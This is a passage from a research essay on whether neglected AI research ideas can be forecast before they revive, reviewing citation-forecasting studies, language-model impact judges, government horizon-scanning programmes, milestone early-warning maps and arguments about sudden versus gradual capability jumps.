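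Richard Klavans, Kevin Boyack and Dewey Murdick (2020) grouped papers into small research communities and forecast which ones would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. They made hundreds of thousands of forecasts, which met an American intelligence research programme's accuracy target in six of nine major fields. Their method could detect a revival only after a community had formed around the old idea, because it forecasts the growth of existing communities.

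Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on AI research in *PreScience*. They trained their forecasting methods on papers from the year to September 2024 and tested them on papers from the following year. For each of 202 topics, they predicted how its share of all papers would change. The best method explained 17% of the variation between topics, while extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15%. For pairs of topics, the straight line did best, explaining 19% of the variation. However, a straight line is almost useless for predicting an awakening, because a neglected topic's past trend is flat.

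Another of their tests is closer to predicting a revival. The researchers gave each program a team of authors and asked which earlier papers the team's next paper would depend on most. If the real paper depended on three earlier ones, they counted how many of the program's top three guesses were right. The best programs got only about 7% right. Most research builds on recent, well-known papers, so guessing which obscure paper a team will revive must be harder.

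### Language models as judges of impact

Since 2025, several groups have tested whether language models can predict a paper's influence from its text. The results can easily mislead, because a model's training data may include accounts of a paper's success. A fair test needs papers that appeared after the training data ended, which leaves little time to observe their influence.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues trained models to pick the more cited paper in a pair. They used 720,341 pairs from the same field and year, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. On 904 pairs from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the best model was right 83.1% of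 the time, up from 71.7% before this training. The improvement held for papers that came out after the underlying models were released, so memory of those papers cannot explain it.

In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from general language models. They asked the models to score recent papers in three areas of AI and compared the scores with a combined measure of citations, use of the papers' software and online attention. The rank correlation was usually below 0.25, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Ranking a whole set of papers is harder than choosing between two with very different citation counts, which probably explains part of the difference from Tong and colleagues' result.

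Ding and colleagues' own program reached a correlation of just over 0.5. It works out the direction each topic is moving and gives high scores to papers that depart from the topic's average in that direction. The researchers trained it on impact figures collected at the end of the study, which a real-time forecaster would not have had.

The program's method would also underrate most sleeping beauties. A 2005 paper on neural networks for vision would have received a low score because computer vision was moving in a different direction. Both Ding and colleagues and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may miss papers that become influential late.

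Even a perfect forecast of a sleeping beauty's citations over its first five years would rank it near the bottom, among the papers that never become important. Ajith and colleagues predicted citations in the first 12 months, with a best rank correlation of 0.53 and an average error of 4.3 citations when the average paper received fewer than six. *LLM4Impact* (2026) reports predictions for up to five years, and on one set of papers its error on a logarithmic scale was about a third larger in the fifth year than in the first.

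### Predicting which ideas will work

Citations measure attention, but a capability jump depends on whether a technique works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a language model can predict which techniques work. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 descriptions of two techniques from the same paper, with the results removed, and asked which had done better on the paper's tests. They had first trained the model on 6,000 older pairs, and they let it search papers from before June 2024, when its original training data ended. At least one technique in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than that.

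The trained system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training was right about half the time. The researchers also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 difficult pairs, with five voting on each pair. The specialists got 22 right and the system got 29. Chance could explain part of that difference, and counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the human score to 27.

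Wen and colleagues then tested the model on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, so it could not have read the answers. It got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak. The test is worth repeating with a few hundred ideas, although testing each idea took researchers more than 100 hours.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, also reached 77%, with a much smaller model. However, they split their main data at random within each period, so the model trained on papers as recent as those in the test. In a second test, on 705 pairs from other areas of AI drawn from papers published in 2024 or later, their best model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%.

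Those scores are hard to interpret because an answer again counted only if it was right in both orders. A model that guesses at random each time would score 25%, but one that guesses at random and then repeats its answer in the other order would score 50%. On the main test, the trained models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of pairs. If they were equally consistent on the newer papers, about 58% of their consistent answers were right, only a little better than chance. The subject and the date changed together, so we can't tell which of them caused the drop. Some of the papers were also not new to GPT-5, whose training data ran to September 2024.

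Most of Mule and colleagues' trained models favoured the newer idea when the difference in results was large. One model's output sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for its choice, although the descriptions of the ideas contained no dates. Guessing that the newer idea is better is often sensible in a fast-moving field, but it is a flaw in a program meant to find neglected old work.

A model could score perfectly on these tests and still miss overlooked techniques, because the tests only cover which technique works better now. In 2015, a model would have been right to pick GANs over diffusion models. A scale-dependent technique may also lose every comparison until enough compute is available. To find such techniques, a model would have to predict how the result will change with more compute, better data or a component that nobody has invented yet.

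### What a real test would require

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of whether a language model can predict which neglected papers will awaken. The obvious test, having a model pick from new papers and waiting to see which awaken, would take too long. By Dey and colleagues' definition, a paper from 2025 cannot be a sleeping beauty until 2035 at the earliest, and by then the model will be long out of date.

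Famous old cases are a poor test for current models, because their training data includes the outcomes. Today's web describes the revival of neural networks, so asking a model trained on it to judge a paper from 1989 mostly tests its memory. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before, say, 2005, and ask it to rank papers that had been neglected until then. They would have to carefully remove later commentary and reprints, and the model would be weaker than current ones because it would have less training text.

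A quicker method would be to take papers that have already been neglected for ten years when a model's training data ends and record which of them awaken, but awakenings are rare. At van Raan's rate of one in 3,150, which allows ten years for the recovery, researchers would need about 95,000 neglected papers to expect 30 awakenings. They could get an answer sooner by following more papers or accepting smaller rises in citations. But a small rise may be luck, and a model that predicted many small rises might still miss the rare paper that leads to a capability jump.

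## Horizon scanning and early warning in practice

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of important developments. Some organisations send people to conferences and build contacts with leading researchers, and others use software to search the published literature. These programs mostly detect research areas that are starting to grow, so they tend to flag an overlooked idea only after researchers have noticed it.

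### FUSE

Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), which ran from 2011 to 2017, is the best-documented attempt to automate the search. IARPA (2011), the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced it as a way to continuously assess new technologies from published papers and patents.

Murdick (2010), in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, set out the targets for prospective contractors. Analysts needed months to review one technical area. The new system was to review every area within 24 hours of receiving a month's publications, and experts were to judge more than 80% of its top suggestions worth a closer look. Requiring expert approval works against neglected ideas. If the system had suggested convolutional networks in 2005, most computer vision experts would probably have called it a false alarm.

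FUSE also defined a technical area as at least 100 related documents, far more than a neglected idea usually has. One of Murdick's examples was genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection. The first articles on them appeared in the 1950s and 1960s and drew little follow-up, and the first international conference was held in 1985. Murdick lists growing computing power among the conditions that helped the method succeed.

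*A Reasoning-based Framework for the Computation of Technical Emergence* (Alexander, 2013) describes the system that the research institute SRI International built for FUSE. Its designers assumed that a technical concept can emerge only if a community forms around it, so they measured how fast the community was growing, whether it had a stable core, and whether its work was spreading to new applications. A paper that nobody cites would score close to zero on all of these. Each indicator was also weak on its own, so SRI combined several. In one sample, 85% of the emerging concepts scored above 2.2 on an indicator, but so did 54% of the other concepts.

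Measuring success turned out to be the hardest part of the programme, according to Klavans, Boyack and colleagues (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, one of whom was Murdick. After trying many measures, the programme borrowed one from weather forecasting, the critical success index:

hits / (hits + false alarms + misses).

Forecasters predict about half of major storms three days ahead, and about two-thirds of their warnings are false alarms. For 100 storms, that means 50 hits, 50 misses and 100 false alarms, which gives an index of 25% (50 hits out of 200). FUSE adopted 25% as its standard for forecasts of research growth.

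IARPA also asked people directly. It says that its ForeST programme had more than 10,000 scientists and engineers forecast the answers to over 700 questions about science and technology, and beat its accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. But somebody has to write each question first, so this approach can't reveal an idea that nobody is asking about. Forecasters also get AI wrong when they are asked the right question. In a tournament covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, subject experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, gave 9%, 7% and 20%.

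### The Map of Science

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adopted the same approach. Its Map of Science, run by the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), sorts the world's research papers into nearly 92,000 clusters and flags those forecast to show "extreme growth", meaning that their share of all papers rises by at least 8% a year over three years.

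In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) tested the original forecasting model on past data and got an average critical success index of 0.17. That score means that about 29% of the model's flags would be right if it flagged as many clusters as actually surged. For AI clusters, the index ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the clustering program grouped papers differently each time it ran.

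In use, the model did worse, with a precision of about 10% according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In the data ETO used to build a replacement, slightly under 9% of clusters had extreme growth, so if the rate was similar when the old model was in use, its flags were hardly better than random picks. The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, and ETO reports huge gains in predictive power. But ETO tested it on held-out clusters from the same years as the training data, which is easier than predicting years the model has never seen.

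Several published forecasts make it possible to check whether this kind of scanning flagged major AI advances.

| Forecast or trial | Some of the areas selected | Major advance to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2014 | Software-defined networks, Twitter event detection, internet of things | Deep learning absent, two years after AlexNet |
| AI applications, 2018 | Generative adversarial networks, image captioning, word embedding | Transformers absent, a year after their introduction |
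| AI, 2020 | Interpretable machine learning, soft robotics, text completion | Text completion present, after GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| AI research relevant to defence, 2024 | Soft robotics, neural rendering, image forgery detection | Large language models absent, two years after ChatGPT |

The 2014 and 2018 lists from Klavans and colleagues include only the top ten, so relevant clusters may have ranked lower. The 2014 forecasts of growth were quite accurate. Eight of the ten areas grew exceptionally fast, and the method identified about three-quarters of the fast-growing clusters in computer vision and language. But an area can attract many more papers without AI systems becoming much more capable, and a capability jump can begin with very few papers.

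The 2020 forecast came closest to success. Rahkovsky and colleagues ranked text completion second among the language clusters they expected to surge by May 2023, and ChatGPT appeared within that period. However, they expected surges in 161 of the 600 AI clusters. The forecast gave some notice of how popular text completion would become, but GPT-3 was already public, so the forecast came after the technical advance.

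In *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, Probasco and Schoeberl (2024) showed AI specialists a small selection of clusters linked to American defence research. The specialists noticed that large language models were missing, which Probasco and Schoeberl attribute to their selection rules and to the delay between a discovery and the papers about it. The exercise did introduce most of the specialists to a fast-growing body of work on image forgery. Those with the widest personal networks got the least from the exercise.

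None of these programmes appears to have flagged a major AI advance before it happened. Newer government efforts mostly study AI systems directly. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, and the International AI Safety Report, backed by about 30 countries, reviews the evidence. Its editors began publishing interim updates in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. This work can quickly show that a jump has happened, but it is not designed to find the next neglected idea.

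### Milestones as early warnings

A different approach is to work backwards from some transformative form of AI. In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone proposed in 2020 that experts list the milestones leading to it and draw arrows from each milestone to the others it would make easier. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the "canaries", because reaching one could speed up progress on many others.

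Cremer and Whittlestone mapped milestones towards AI that matches an average adult at economically useful mental work. They interviewed 25 experts, mostly in machine learning and computer science, asking questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. From the answers they compiled 34 milestones, including causal reasoning, common sense and the ability to keep learning. They drew the arrows between milestones themselves, and stress that theirs is only one of many possible maps.

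Two canaries, or early warning signs, emerged. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store, retrieve and revise knowledge. It was expected to help a system keep learning, handle changing data, and plan when rewards come long after actions. The second was symbol-like representations, which break an input into separate parts that a system can recombine. These were expected to support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory.

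Events since then have exposed a weakness in this method. Language models became good at grammar and mathematics without developers first announcing a breakthrough in symbol-like representations. The models may well contain such representations, but researchers would have to look for them afterwards. A scanner waiting for that canary could have missed the abilities it was supposed to announce. A useful canary needs a test that people can run and a specific result that would count as a warning.

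Watching for milestones has an advantage over scanning papers because it doesn't depend on a work's popularity. If an obscure group published a system that passed the test, the warning would be as clear as if Google had. But the map doesn't show which method will reach the milestone, so it doesn't help in choosing which old papers to read. The two approaches can be combined, and Cremer and Whittlestone suggest automatically collecting new papers relevant to each canary. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), they later presented the method as an aid to democratic governance of AI.

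AI researchers tend to name tests of capability when asked what evidence would change their minds about how soon AI could automate their work. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), coding ability came up eight times, often with reference to METR's time horizons, and a large boost to researchers' productivity came up three times.

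### Two kinds of jump

The amount of warning a neglected idea would give depends largely on how much compute it needs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in 2025 that the next major approach to AI could need very little compute. He takes the human brain as proof that a much more powerful way of learning than that of today's language models is possible, and expects somebody to find it eventually.

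Byrnes argues that such a system could become very powerful with little warning. A language model imitates human writing, so even a mediocre one can be useful. A system that had to work everything out for itself might look useless until nearly all of its parts were right, and by then it would need little further research to surpass people. A small group could go from results that nobody notices to a very powerful system within a couple of years, or much less. Byrnes is mainly concerned with undiscovered methods, but the same reasoning would apply to a method in an old paper.

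Rules based on compute would not catch such a project. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when training passes 10^25 operations. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running for a month at 40% of their peak speed perform about 8 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold. Barnett's estimates suggest that this much compute is enough to develop many of the techniques in current models.

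Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress in 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so when many people are trying, the worse version comes first. The case histories partly support this. Convolutional networks won a traffic-sign contest the year before AlexNet, and diffusion models produced blurry pictures in 2015, years before they produced good ones. These weaker versions were public, but most people who could have used them paid little attention. Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to expect warning signs, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone will act on them.

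Gradualists can also point to the experiments in which most of the measured gain came from scale-dependent techniques. If that holds generally, a small group could invent the next important method but would need a much larger budget to get most of the benefit. Byrnes could reasonably reply that those experiments only compared language models with one another, so they can't show how much compute a different approach would need.

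Another reply is that language models will reach the same abilities first, or will discover the new method themselves as part of a fast but continuous trend. Byrnes considered this reply and doubted that language models could do so, but the rapid growth in time horizons since then has strengthened it. A new method also has less room to cause a jump if it arrives when existing systems already do most research tasks.

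An idea that works well only at large scale should produce more warning signs, because companies have to order chips, build data centres and secure electricity, often years in advance. Anyone who has tested the method at several smaller sizes can also estimate the scale at which it will outperform other methods. But large chip purchases look much the same whatever the company plans to train, so outsiders may know that a very large training run is coming without knowing that it uses a new method.

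### What a scanner could watch

The case histories suggest several signals that might come before a revival.

Newly affordable compute takes the least work to track. An analyst could list methods that researchers dropped as too slow, estimate the compute each would need for a fair test, and check every year which tests had come within a university's budget. A test that needs $1 million of compute now will cost about $31,000 in ten years if the price of compute halves every two years. Updating the list might take one specialist a few weeks a year. The likely problem is too many false alarms, because cheaper chips make hundreds of methods affordable at about the same time.

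New datasets can give a more specific warning. ImageNet was available three years before AlexNet, and someone who knew the earlier work on convolutional networks could have asked how well these networks would perform if trained on so many labelled photographs. Following the main releases would probably take a specialist a few days a month. However, most datasets lead to nothing remarkable, and the most valuable ones may now be private. Someone watching datasets could also easily have missed reasoning models, because people had been collecting mathematics problems long before models were good enough to learn from them.

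Tests of old methods at larger scale provide the most direct evidence. A team could compare an old method with a current one at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 operations to see whether the gap is closing. The six runs would take about 15 hours on one H100 and cost around $40 at $2.50 an hour. Testing 1,000 methods would cost about $40,000, or $800,000 if each needed twenty rounds of tuning. Labour would cost much more, since 1,000 ideas would take about 50 person-years at the 100 hours per idea that Wen and colleagues' researchers needed. The tests would still miss a method whose advantage begins above 10^19 operations, or one that lacks a supporting technique.

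Citations from a new field are a plausible sign of a revival because many sleeping beauties were rediscovered outside their own disciplines. Checking for them automatically costs almost nothing once someone has paid for the database, but the citations may come too late to give warning. Apparently nobody cited the 2022 paper that anticipated Muon until Muon's developers did, so a citation alert would have come after the revival. Databases add a further delay, and ETO's *Documentation* for the Map of Science advises caution with data from the latest one to two years.

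Comparing the wording of papers could help find neglected ones, because it works even if nobody has cited them. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* describes a switch from grouping papers by citations alone to using both citations and similar text. This might place a neglected paper beside current work on the same problem. It would work less well when two fields use different words for the same idea, as with fast weights and attention.

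The history of reasoning models suggests that another early signal is a model occasionally succeeding at a task it usually fails, because reinforcement learning can then reward those successes. Testing for this by giving a model 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems takes little compute compared with training it, and would have been informative in 2023. The test's main weakness is that it applies only to methods that build on an existing model. Outsiders also can't run it on models that companies keep private.

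### When laboratories publish less

Early warning is harder if the people reviving an idea don't publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, university researchers score companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also revised the criteria.

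ETO's *Red-hot topics in AI research* still describes AI's research culture as remarkably open, while noting that parts of that culture may be changing. Chinese developers in particular continue to publish detailed accounts of their models, but these accounts can come late. DeepSeek described how to train a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first one.

A company may also keep the model itself private. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named companies doing this to gain an advantage in their own research as a milestone to watch for. A jump could then happen inside a company well before it showed up in any public capability record.

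If a company revives an idea from a 1992 paper in secret, the original paper is still public. But outsiders don't see the later paper that would have drawn attention to it, or the citations that would have followed. Secrecy therefore hinders scanning for awakenings more than it hinders testing old methods.

A sudden drop in publications can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals, and suspected that the United States was building a bomb. A scanner could check whether a laboratory's researchers suddenly stop publishing on a subject. This takes little effort, but researchers also stop publishing because they have changed jobs or the work has failed.

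### AI agents that search and re-test old work

AI has made old results much easier to find. In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he didn't know about. One of the problems had been solved about twenty years earlier. The employees were wrong to present the solutions as new mathematics, but GPT-5's results were a good demonstration that AI can find forgotten work.

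Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this more systematically in January 2026. They used a system based on Gemini to go through about 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and reported progress on 13. Five had apparently new solutions, and eight already had solutions in the literature. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult.

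These searches had two advantages that a search for neglected machine learning techniques would lack. Each began with a precise question, and a mathematician could check the answer by reading the proof. A paper on a neglected technique can't establish how well the technique will work on hardware developed after the paper was published.

Agents seem most promising for finding overlooked combinations of ideas when researchers already know what is missing. For example, the mathematical shortcuts that made Muon and the delta rule practical had been in print for decades. In each case, a researcher could have described the problem to an agent and asked whether another field had solved it.

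Re-testing is harder to automate, because the agent has to get someone else's method working and tune it fairly. In June 2025, a group led by researchers at Meta asked agents to reproduce a series of known improvements to the training of a small language model. The agents struggled even with detailed descriptions of each change. Agents have improved a lot since then, and if they can now do most of this work reliably, the cost of computing would replace the 50 person-years of labor in the earlier example.

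False alarms would also matter less if tests took little time and compute. Suppose a team re-tests 1,000 methods, of which five are useful, and each of the other 995 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The first round produces about 50 false leads. Repeating the test on those leaves two or three, and a third round will probably remove them. A forecaster who predicts citations can't check the flagged papers this quickly. Repetition doesn't help with systematic errors, though, because an agent that tunes a method badly will probably do so every time.

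The same tools are available to anyone who wants to build more capable systems. A small group might soon work through an old literature in weeks instead of years, which would make the situation Byrnes describes more likely and leave less time to notice it. Cremer and Whittlestone warned that identifying the most important milestones could help people reach them sooner. Similarly, if a government re-tested 1,000 neglected methods and published the results, every laboratory would learn which ones to try.
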